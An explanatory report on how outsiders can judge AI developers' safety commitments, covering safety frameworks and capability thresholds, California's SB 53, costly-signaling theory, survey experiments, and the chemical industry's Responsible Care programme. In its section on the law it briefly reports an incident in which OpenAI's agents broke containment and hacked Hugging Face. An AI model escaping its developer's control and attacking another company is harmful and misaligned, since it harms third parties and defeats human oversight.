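# Reading AI developers' safety commitments from public signals

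## What AI developers promise and why outsiders struggle to check it

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that it will do something, or refrain from something, for the sake of safety. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have made many such commitments. They have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided, and to put safeguards in place for models that have those abilities. Some have also promised to stop developing or releasing a model that they cannot make safe enough. Most of these promises were voluntary at first. To judge how far to rely on them, legislators, customers and researchers have to work largely from what the companies choose to publish.

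### Pledges to governments, company frameworks and one-off statements

The first large set of commitments dates from July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them. The companies said they would test their major new models with "red teams", people who try to make a model misbehave. They would share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on every significant new model, study social harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems like cancer and climate change.

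Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it initially applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so it didn't cover a new model from a company slightly behind the leaders. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the scope in September 2023 to models stronger than the signatory's own best, and that the number of signatories had grown to sixteen by July 2024. They also found much of the wording too vague to test. For instance, companies promised to commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but it is unclear when a team counts as empowered. To score the companies, Wang and colleagues had to turn the eight points into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and the results varied widely.

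In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second, more demanding set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in connection with a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies initially signed, including Chinese, Korean, Emirati and French ones. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), each company promised to name thresholds at which a severe risk would become "intolerable", explain how it would keep its models below them, and publish all this before the next summit, in France. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

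The Seoul signatories had to publish a safety framework, in which a developer states which model abilities count as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its version the Frontier Safety Framework.

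Besides these documents, companies and their executives make one-off statements in interviews, blog posts and press briefings. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was adding stronger monitoring throughout model development and devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Executives also use such statements to limit what their companies commit to. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". One-off statements are the hardest to hold anyone to, because they usually come without a procedure for reporting whether the company kept its word.

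### How a safety framework works

AI developers' safety commitments centre on a conditional promise that if a model turns out to be capable of X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place or will not proceed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve existing frameworks.

The condition is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers duties under the framework once a model reaches it. OpenAI uses two, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High when it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can be connected to equipment and carry out the whole engineering process without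 human intervention. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

An invented developer, Halden, illustrates the rest of the mechanism. Halden's framework sets a hacking threshold, which a model reaches if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Halden cannot try this on real companies, so its engineers build 20 imitation networks and decide that five successful break-ins will count as reaching the threshold. They test before each release and again after any substantial further training. A weak test would understate the model's abilities, so they remove the training that makes it refuse such tasks, give it hacking tools and let it try many times, a practice called capability elicitation. The model breaks into seven of the 20 networks,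 which counts as reaching the threshold.

Halden must now protect the weights well enough to keep out a professional criminal gang, and it must put a filter between the model and its customers that blocks requests for help with attacks. A red team spends two weeks trying to get past the filter. If the team succeeds, the condition for halting applies, and Halden may not release the model until it has repaired the filter. The framework also has a higher threshold, for models that could break into the control systems of a power grid. If a model in training reaches that threshold before Halden's security is ready, Halden must stop training it.

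Real frameworks differ in how much of this chain they include. By METR's count in December 2025, nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven companies said they intended to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, which is a serious gap because every later step depends on the test result. All twelve explained how they would update their frameworks.

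On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal tests on Astra, a model it had not yet released, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had no proof that Astra was that capable, but it thought the possibility warranted a public warning. Eleven days later, Axios reported, the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement alone whether OpenAI was sensibly updating an ageing document or changing a rule just as it began to constrain the company.

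### System cards and risk reports

Most of what the public learns about such tests comes from system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to describe tests, risks and safeguards. The practice matches the sixth White House commitment, in which companies promised a report for each significant release covering its safety evaluations, important limitations and adversarial testing results. The promise on dangerous capabilities had an exception for results that would be irresponsible to disclose. Halden's system card would report the result of seven networks out of 20, mention the filter, and probably leave out how the red team attacked it.

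A system card is tied to a release, so it leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Risk reports cover those models too, periodically assessing the risks from all of a developer's models. Anthropic added risk reports to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0 (February 2026), and version 3.4, in effect since July, has rules on their timing, contents, redaction and outside review. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes part in governing the company, has had the power since April to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewer.

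### The law

California turned part of this voluntary practice into law with Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer is large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duty from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for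 general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk.

SB 53 changes the legal status of a developer's safety framework more than its content. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards, but the law doesn't specify what any threshold should be. The developer can also revise the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The duty to report accidents is also narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

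### Four questions that people often confuse

People who argue about whether a company "takes its commitments seriously" may be arguing about what it promised, whether it kept the promise, whether it would keep it even at great sacrifice, or whether keeping it would make the model safe. These questions require different evidence, and answering one well does little to answer the others.

Halden's framework forbids "release" without a working filter. What that promises depends on whether "release" includes use by Halden's own engineers, who may use the model for months before any customer does. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties and deals with internal use separately, so the choice of verb matters. A careful reader can often settle such questions from the text, or at least see where it leaves them open.

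Whether Halden kept the promise depends on its conduct, such as whether it tested the final model or an earlier version, and whether the filter was running on launch day. A lack of public evidence doesn't necessarily mean the company did anything wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that, of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company may have honoured the others without leaving any public evidence.

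Suppose the record is complete and Halden did everything it said it would. The filter was ready in time, and Halden gave up almost nothing by complying. An outsider can learn very little from this about what Halden would do if the filter needed six more months while a rival was about to launch. A company could keep a clean record in such easy cases with a firm resolve to stop or with none.

Halden's model could still be dangerous. The imitation networks may have been poor copies of real ones, or the model may pose a risk that the framework doesn't cover. According to METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and the Emirati company G42's covered biological threats and hacking. Full compliance with either framework wouldn't show whether a model might escape its developer's control. A company can also break a commitment without making anyone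 less safe, for example by missing a publication deadline.

### Why outsiders are badly placed

The developer holds nearly all the evidence, including test logs, records of internal use and unreleased models. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Developers may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe and justify the cuts where they can. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, but an outsider cannot tell whether a given cut protects the public or spares the company embarrassment. Anthropic, for example, says it redacts parts of its public safety roadmap, a list of goals for its safety work, partly because the full text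 would reveal too much to attackers about its current protections. All full-time employees can read the complete version.

Developers also write the rules they are checked against. Gallagher, whose organisation, the Midas Project, tracks changes to companies' safety policies, objects that Anthropic used a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the Framework would probably find it compliant but would learn little.

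The companies then judge their own compliance. Those that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to continue developing and deploying a model only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold. Wang and colleagues found that no one set up a mechanism to monitor what companies did under the White House commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher), because the opposite finding could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But a company under that pressure can read an ambiguous test result in its own favour without openly breaking a rule, and outsiders are least likely to see this kind of departure.

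There is still a case for the arrangement, because companies know their systems best and legislators who set technical rules in a fast-moving field may set the wrong ones. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, defend SB 53 on these grounds. They describe an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. They add that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems, so for now the state relies on companies' claims more than it can verify them.

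Meanwhile, outsiders have to piece together a judgment from what a company gives up by making a promise, experiments and case studies on such signals, the wording of the frameworks, and scorecards and checks of particular releases. They can also consider what companies did when a commitment became burdensome, disclosures from employees and lawsuits, and reports from the few assessors with access inside the companies.

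## Signaling theory and when a costly act reveals intentions

Any developer can announce that it will hold back a dangerous model. The announcement is cheap talk if a developer loses the same amount by making it whether or not it means it, because a company that would release the model anyway has just as much reason to make the announcement. Economists and political scientists have studied since the 1950s how the sender of a message can be more convincing. Their usual answer is a costly signal, a statement or act that makes the sender lose something, either immediately or if the sender goes back on it. But not every loss tells an audience something about the sender's intentions, and much of the theory concerns which losses do.

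### Costs that only a committed sender would bear

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell which applicants are productive before hiring them. In the paper's main example, a productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but an amount y of it costs an unproductive worker y, counting effort as well as money, and a productive worker only y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to everyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises the wage by 1, so productive workers do it if y*/2 is less than 1, and unproductive workers don't if y* is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants correctly, and the employer, who sees how they perform after hiring, has no reason to change it.

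The same reasoning works for any sender and audience. If R is the reward for convincing the audience and c is the cost of sending the signal, the signal separates committed senders from uncommitted ones when

c(committed) < R < c(uncommitted).

Suppose two AI developers, one committed to safety and one not, can each invite outside inspectors to watch how they train their models. The inspections cost the committed developer 2, mostly in staff time. They cost the uncommitted one 8, because inspectors would find shortcuts it would have to give up. If winning the public's trust is worth 5, the committed developer gains 3 by inviting inspectors and the uncommitted one would lose 3. Only the committed developer invites them, so the invitation is a separating signal. If trust is worth 10, perhaps because a large government contract depends on it, the developers would gain 8 and 2, so both invite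 inspectors. If trust is worth 1, neither does. In the last two cases, the developers' choices don't help an observer tell which one is committed.

The signal works because the two costs differ, and their size matters much less. If inspections cost both developers 8, no reward could induce one of them to invite inspectors and not the other. With costs of 7 and 8, only a reward between 7 and 8 would do so. A large safety budget therefore proves little about a company's sincerity if an uncommitted company would have spent the same amount for the same reward. Spence also found that raising an education requirement, within the range that only productive workers would meet, costs those workers more without giving the employer any new information.

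AI developers differ from job applicants in two ways. Spence deliberately modelled people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling, whereas a handful of AI developers face the same legislators and customers year after year. Employers also eventually see how productive each worker is, which corrects mistaken beliefs about education, but outsiders rarely see whether a developer would have given up a profitable release, so they can misread a signal for years.

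### Tying hands and sinking costs

Reputation has a larger role in theories of how governments signal to each other. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a threat or commitment credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that is costly to break, typically because voters would punish them for backing down. Honest and dishonest leaders both bear sunk costs, but a leader who follows through avoids the penalty for backing down.

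If honest senders lose nothing by tying their hands, they should make the strongest promise they can. According to Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Fearon therefore concluded that a limited signal of resolve conveys weakness. By that reasoning, the many escape clauses in AI developers' promises would suggest weak resolve. But Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments avoid tying their hands even when they are serious, because a binding commitment could drag them into the wrong war. A developer could likewise hedge its promise to halt because it fears that a faulty test would force it into a pointless halt. Hedging alone doesn't show whether a developer lacks resolve or has this fear.

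### Four ways to pay for a signal

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ in two respects: when the sender incurs the cost, and whether it depends on what the sender does later. These two yes-or-no properties give four combinations, of which earlier researchers had named only two. Quek called the others installment costs and reducible costs, and tested all four in survey experiments. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the scheme to AI, and the examples below come from its summary.

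| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking the promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | At the outset | No | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
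| Reducible cost | At the outset | Yes, the sender can offset the cost by keeping the promise | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Quek illustrates installment costs with a nuclear base that the United States builds in an ally's territory. Building it is a sunk cost, and guarding and staffing it for decades is an installment cost. The audience has to wonder whether the later payments will continue unless the sender cannot escape them, for instance because dismantling the base would cost more than keeping it. Halden, the invented developer from the previous section, might promise five years of outside verification and then cancel the contract in the second year. To make the promise credible, Halden would also need to tie its hands, for example by agreeing to a heavy cancellation fee.

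Reducible costs make a promise easier to keep. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately, but it will suffer less if it goes to war, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. Halden could similarly buy strong protection for its model weights before any of its models needs it. If a model then crosses the hacking threshold, Halden will already have paid for part of what its framework requires. If Halden abandons the framework, it will lose much of the benefit of that spending.

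CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which senders are penalised if they back down. Strictly, this covers only some of the four mechanisms, since a company that has sunk money into a testing facility cannot recover it even by keeping its word. Many real acts also combine several mechanisms. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also improves the odds of winning a war. Bluffing is possible in a model with both effects, but not when a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands. Engineers can likewise use a testing facility to make a product more capable as well as to find dangers. Identifying a signal's mechanism is therefore not enough to establish how much the signal is worth. A public commitment to test models, for instance, ties a company's hands only if somebody would notice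 a breach and penalise the company for it, and is otherwise cheap talk.

### Why a sincere promise can break

A promise backed only by a penalty holds as long as the developer would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Suppose a developer called Halden promises never to release a model without a working filter. When it makes the promise, releasing a model early without one would gain it 3 but lose it 8 through departing customers, resignations and fines. Halden means what it says, and observers are right to believe it. Three years later, the market is ten times as large. An early release would now gain Halden 30, while the loss from breaking the promise has risen only to 15. The same managers now have a strong reason to break a promise they made in good faith.

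The stakes for the real companies have grown. By May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $730 billion, according to Axios' *CEOs go bargain hunting for AI* (2026). California's maximum fine of $1 million for breaking one's own safety framework is about a millionth of Anthropic's valuation. A company would not gain its whole value by breaking one rule, but the comparison suggests that customers, employees and investors have to supply most of the deterrent. Delays have also become expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a new model earns good margins for only a few months, until competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period.

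*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a more extreme version of the problem, in which the US government tries to convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the paper's model, a public promise restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what that government would gain from dominance. With a penalty that large, restrained and aggressive governments both make the promise and keep it. Rivals still cannot tell which kind of government they face, but they no longer need to. This differs from the mechanism Spence described. The inspections in the earlier example revealed what kind of company had sent the invitation, whereas a promise with a large enough penalty makes the company's character less important.

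Patell and Guest also worked out when such a promise would reveal the sender's intentions. An uncommitted sender can make the promise, gain trust, and later keep or break it, whichever suits it better. It will decline to promise only if both options are worse than distrust. Suppose that distrust would cost a developer 3, because legislators would respond with stricter rules. Keeping the promise would cost an uncommitted developer 5 in lost sales. Breaking it would bring in 6 and cost 10 in penalties, a net loss of 4. The uncommitted developer then prefers distrust and makes no promise, while a committed developer, which would have acted as promised anyway, makes one. If the penalty falls from 10 to 8, the net loss from breaking the promise is only 2, so the uncommitted developer also makes the promise and later breaks it.

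In the same model, sunk costs never distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one, because the aggressive one gains more from being trusted. Both want to avoid an attack by worried rivals, but the aggressive government also wants the chance to dominate them later. If avoiding an attack is worth 3 and dominance is worth 6, a restrained government will accept a sunk cost of up to 3 to be trusted, and an aggressive one up to 9. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one. Patell and Guest show that installment costs fail for the same reason.

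This could apply to AI companies too, since strict regulation would hurt a company more if it was planning to cut corners. Building a testing facility can also be a signal, because a company that intends to use the facility benefits from it in a way that a company building one for show does not. The net cost is then lower for the committed company, as Spence's condition requires, so the spending is some evidence of commitment. An outsider who hears of a large safety investment can ask what a committed developer would gain from it that an uncommitted one would not.

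### How much one act should change a belief

In most of the examples so far, one kind of sender acts and the other doesn't. In practice, uncommitted companies sometimes do what committed ones do, so an observer can only become more or less confident that a company is committed. Spence already treated hiring this way, with employers revising their probabilities after each new piece of evidence. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for calculating how large each revision should be.

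Take 100 developers, of which half are committed to safety. Suppose that in a given year 80% of the committed ones delay a release and 40% of the uncommitted ones do. That makes 40 delays by committed developers and 20 by uncommitted ones. An observer who knows only that a developer delayed a release should conclude that it is committed with a probability of 40 out of 60, or 67%. As a formula:

P(committed | delay) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

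A single delay is weak evidence of commitment. Committed developers are twice as likely to delay, so one delay doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 and raises the observer's confidence from 50% to 67%. A more sceptical observer who started at 20% would reach only 33%. A second delay would raise the first observer's confidence to 80% if the two delays were independent, but would add almost nothing if a shortage of chips caused both. An on-time release is stronger evidence in this example, and it counts against commitment. Ten committed developers and 30 uncommitted ones released on time, so an observer who sees no delay should lower the probability of commitment from 50% to 25%.

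The percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. But the example shows that the conclusion depends heavily on how often uncommitted developers delay. If only 5% of them did, one delay would raise the probability to 94%. The 40% reflects all the reasons other than safety that a company may have for waiting. The model may cost too much to run, a competitor's setback may have made the release less urgent, or the lawyers may be worried about copyright. Each such reason makes an uncommitted company more likely to delay, so a delay is weaker evidence of commitment.

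Observers can learn more by looking for details that are more likely if a developer is committed to safety than under the rival explanations. A delay that ends as soon as a filter passes its tests fits a safety motive better than one that ends when new chips arrive. A delay also fits that motive better if it lets a competitor launch first. Apparent bad news, such as OpenAI's decision to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, needs the same care. Yoder observes that states with hostile aims have an incentive to misstate which issue lies behind their conduct, presenting cooperative acts as concerning the issues that matter most to the other side and uncooperative acts as concerning minor ones. An AI company has a similar incentive to attribute its delays to safety and its weakened rules to clearer drafting.

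Companies also choose which facts to publicise. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, notes that a developer can mislead without saying anything untrue, for example by publicising a good result on one measure and omitting a poor result on a related one. An outsider who hears of a safety delay should therefore ask how likely an uncommitted company would be to delay and how likely it would be to announce the delay.

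### Where AI companies differ from states

Most of this theory grew out of the study of threats, in which a government tries to convince a rival that it will fight. AI developers instead want to convince the public that they will be careful. Yoder calls the equivalent among states reassurance and argues that it is systematically harder than making a credible threat. A determined government can often commit itself to fight without sacrificing anything, but the main gestures of reassurance, such as reducing its forces, leave even a peaceful state more exposed to third parties. Peaceful states therefore hesitate to make them, and hostile states can easily copy the weaker gestures that remain. A careful AI developer considering a six-month pause has the same difficulty, because it would lose business to its rivals whatever its motives. Its refusal to pause while they continue is therefore weaker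 evidence of bad faith than it may seem.

A sender whose power is growing has an especially hard time reassuring others. In Yoder's account, a rising state has good reason to cooperate while others can still block its rise, even if it plans to behave differently later. A young AI company likewise depends on investors, the goodwill of legislators, and researchers who care about safety. It might make the same promises whether or not it was committed to them, so its early record is a poor guide to what it will do once it is dominant.

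The people who could punish a broken promise may be unwilling or unable to do so. Yoder notes that hawkish voters seldom punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to a rival, and that allies with no other protector cannot credibly threaten to leave. By analogy, investors may welcome the end of an expensive safety rule, and customers who have built products on a company's models may find it hard to switch. In other respects, companies are easier to hold to their promises than the state assumed in Patell and Guest's most pessimistic results, which is so powerful that nobody could punish it afterwards. AI developers still answer to courts and regulators, and their employees can resign.

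A company also speaks to several audiences at once, which can spoil a signal that would otherwise work. Spence notes in a footnote that education may bring returns besides a higher wage, such as status, and that these count as part of the reward. In the earlier example, inspections separated the two developers when trust was worth 5. If inviting inspectors also impresses investors, and that is worth another 5, the total reward is 10 and both developers send the invitation. When OpenAI warned in August that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, a regulator could have seen candour and an investor an advertisement for a powerful product. A signal can also have costs that the sender did not intend. CSET's example is US government statements on democratic AI, which affirm American values but may alienate partners who don't share them and invite charges of hypocrisy.

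Fearon, as quoted by Yoder, thought that tying one's hands works less well over long periods because "leaders and circumstances change over time". Patell and Guest add this to their model by letting a restrained government turn aggressive with some probability. Even if the original promise was sincere, a rival should trust it only if that probability is below the loss from acting now divided by the loss from being betrayed later. Suppose a country would lose 1 from unnecessary regulation and 10 from betrayal by a powerful AI company. Its legislators should then stop relying on the company's promise once they think there is more than a 10% chance that a new chief executive, or a change of heart in the current one, will undo it.

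Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. One of their proposals is an escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its commitment. It would stand to lose the assets even if nobody was angry about a broken commitment. An escrow could also work for a company, but the deposit would have to exceed what the company would gain by breaking its commitment, and that gain may keep growing.

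A more basic problem is that companies can fake many signals. Rosenstock argues that outsiders cannot detect intentions at all, and so cannot distinguish a company that sincerely adopts ethical principles from one that copies the wording to please customers. Even if the people who wrote the principles meant them, they may have no power over what the company does. Rosenstock therefore recommends signals that are hard to produce unless the underlying facts are true. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator demonstrates its agility, whereas harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. High cost and difficulty of faking both deter senders who lack the quality being signaled. Even a good signal can become less reliable once people reward it. If customers choose models by their score on one safety test, developers will train for that test, and the score will become a worse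 measure of safety. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The facts that are hard for an AI developer to fake are often ones it wants to keep secret. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, writes that outsiders would need to be confident that the developer's statements about its tests, its safeguards and the uses of its models are complete and accurate, and that any change in its intentions would become visible early enough for others to respond. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm particular claims without publishing the evidence, and that authorities could pay whistleblowers who expose false ones, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. Such payments would raise the cost of lying but cost an honest developer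 very little, which is the kind of difference Spence's condition requires.

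## Experiments on costly signals and the record of voluntary pledges in other industries

A costly signal persuades only if its audience draws the right conclusion from the cost. Political scientists and economists have tested whether people do this by presenting them with a threat or promise, varying what it costs the sender, and recording how much they believe it. Other researchers have compared voluntary pledges by chemical companies and large greenhouse gas emitters with the companies' later emissions.

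### How people respond to the cost of a signal

Quek tested all four mechanisms from the previous section on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory. The threat cost X either 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Some participants read that X had already paid and could not recover the money, others that X would get it back by carrying out the threat, and others read versions for the remaining two mechanisms. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

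| Type of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A threat with a cost of 10 was more believable than a free one under three of the mechanisms. With installment costs, the gain was small enough to be chance (p = 0.147), perhaps because people discount future payments. A cost of 2 helped only when the sender could recover it.

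At cost 0, when the threat was free, the four groups' average ratings still ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, depending on how the experimenter had described the cost. That range of 1.34 is larger than the effect of a high cost under every mechanism except reducible costs. The wording of a pledge may therefore influence an audience as much as its cost does.

In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) had people play signaling games for money, online and in a laboratory. Senders given a strong reason to fight paid a sunk cost more often than the others, as theory predicts. Receivers gave way equally often whether or not the sender had paid, even though payment was evidence of a strong reason to fight. Among those who received a threat that cost the sender nothing, 51% gave way online and 56% in the laboratory.

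Sending the signal in those games cost 2, which in theory was enough to separate resolved senders from the rest. Receivers ignored it. The later participants also ignored a sunk cost of 2, but they believed senders who paid a sunk cost of 10. People seem to respond to the size of a cost rather than to the difference between senders that Spence's theory depends on. Outsiders who judge AI developers this way will give too little credit for a cheap step that only a careful developer would take.

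Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found a similar error with promises. In this online game, 204 participants took turns in two roles. A receiver could split 16 tokens evenly with a sender or hand them all over, in which case they grew to 24 and the sender could share them or keep everything. Beforehand, the sender could promise to share, but only after moving between 0 and 20 sliders to set positions, which took about a minute for all 20. Receivers trusted promises made after moving 20 sliders more often than promises made after moving one (p = 0.001), but Bradley found no significant difference in how often senders kept them. Each participant made five decisions as a receiver and only one as a sender, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in honesty. Yet receivers did not say that they expected the 20-slider promises to be kept more often. They may have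 wanted to reward the effort, though a second experiment testing this was inconclusive.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and with the public. Both tying hands and sinking costs made a country seem more resolved to both groups. But the politicians differed widely in how credible they found the same signal, and their outlook on foreign policy explained the differences better than their military or political experience did. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun also dispute, in *Price of Peace*, that costly signals mean the same thing to everyone who sees them. A legislator who already distrusts technology companies may see the same pledge differently from one who doesn't.

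Most of these experiments concern threats rather than reassurance. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, tested both. Participants saw mobilising a small part of an army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. If the same bias applies to companies, one broken commitment will damage a developer's reputation more than several kept ones improve it, and a sincere developer may get little credit for a real sacrifice. But none of these experiments involved AI companies, and participants read only a few sentences about unnamed countries, whereas specialists can study a safety framework for weeks.

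### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes mainly in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

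The programme resembled today's safety frameworks in several ways. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

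King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, measured the effect without using these self-assessments. Since 1987, US manufacturing plants that handle more than a threshold amount of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. Companies supply the figures themselves, but the law requires them from members and non-members alike. King and Lenox used reports up to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, added up each plant's emissions, and calculated what a plant of its size and type would normally emit in that year. A company's score measured how far its plants were above or below that norm, so being small or making cleaner products did not improve it.

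Companies that polluted more than the norm were more likely to be members. Members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme helped, and weaker reason to think that it made members worse.

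After Responsible Care began, the yearly rate at which non-members reduced their toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2. Without non-members for comparison, nobody could have seen this difference, and the association could have presented the industry's overall cut of nearly half over the period as a success for the programme. AI has no equivalent comparison group, because the leading developers have all made safety commitments. If their models become safer, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the commitments were responsible.

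Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start, and they may have improved in ways the data don't cover, such as preventing accidents. King and Lenox think opportunism is the likelier explanation. Membership made clean and dirty companies look alike, so a dirty one could join for protection against critics and then make less effort to improve. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each company a reason to leave the effort to others. AI developers have the same reason if an accident at one of them would bring stricter rules for all.

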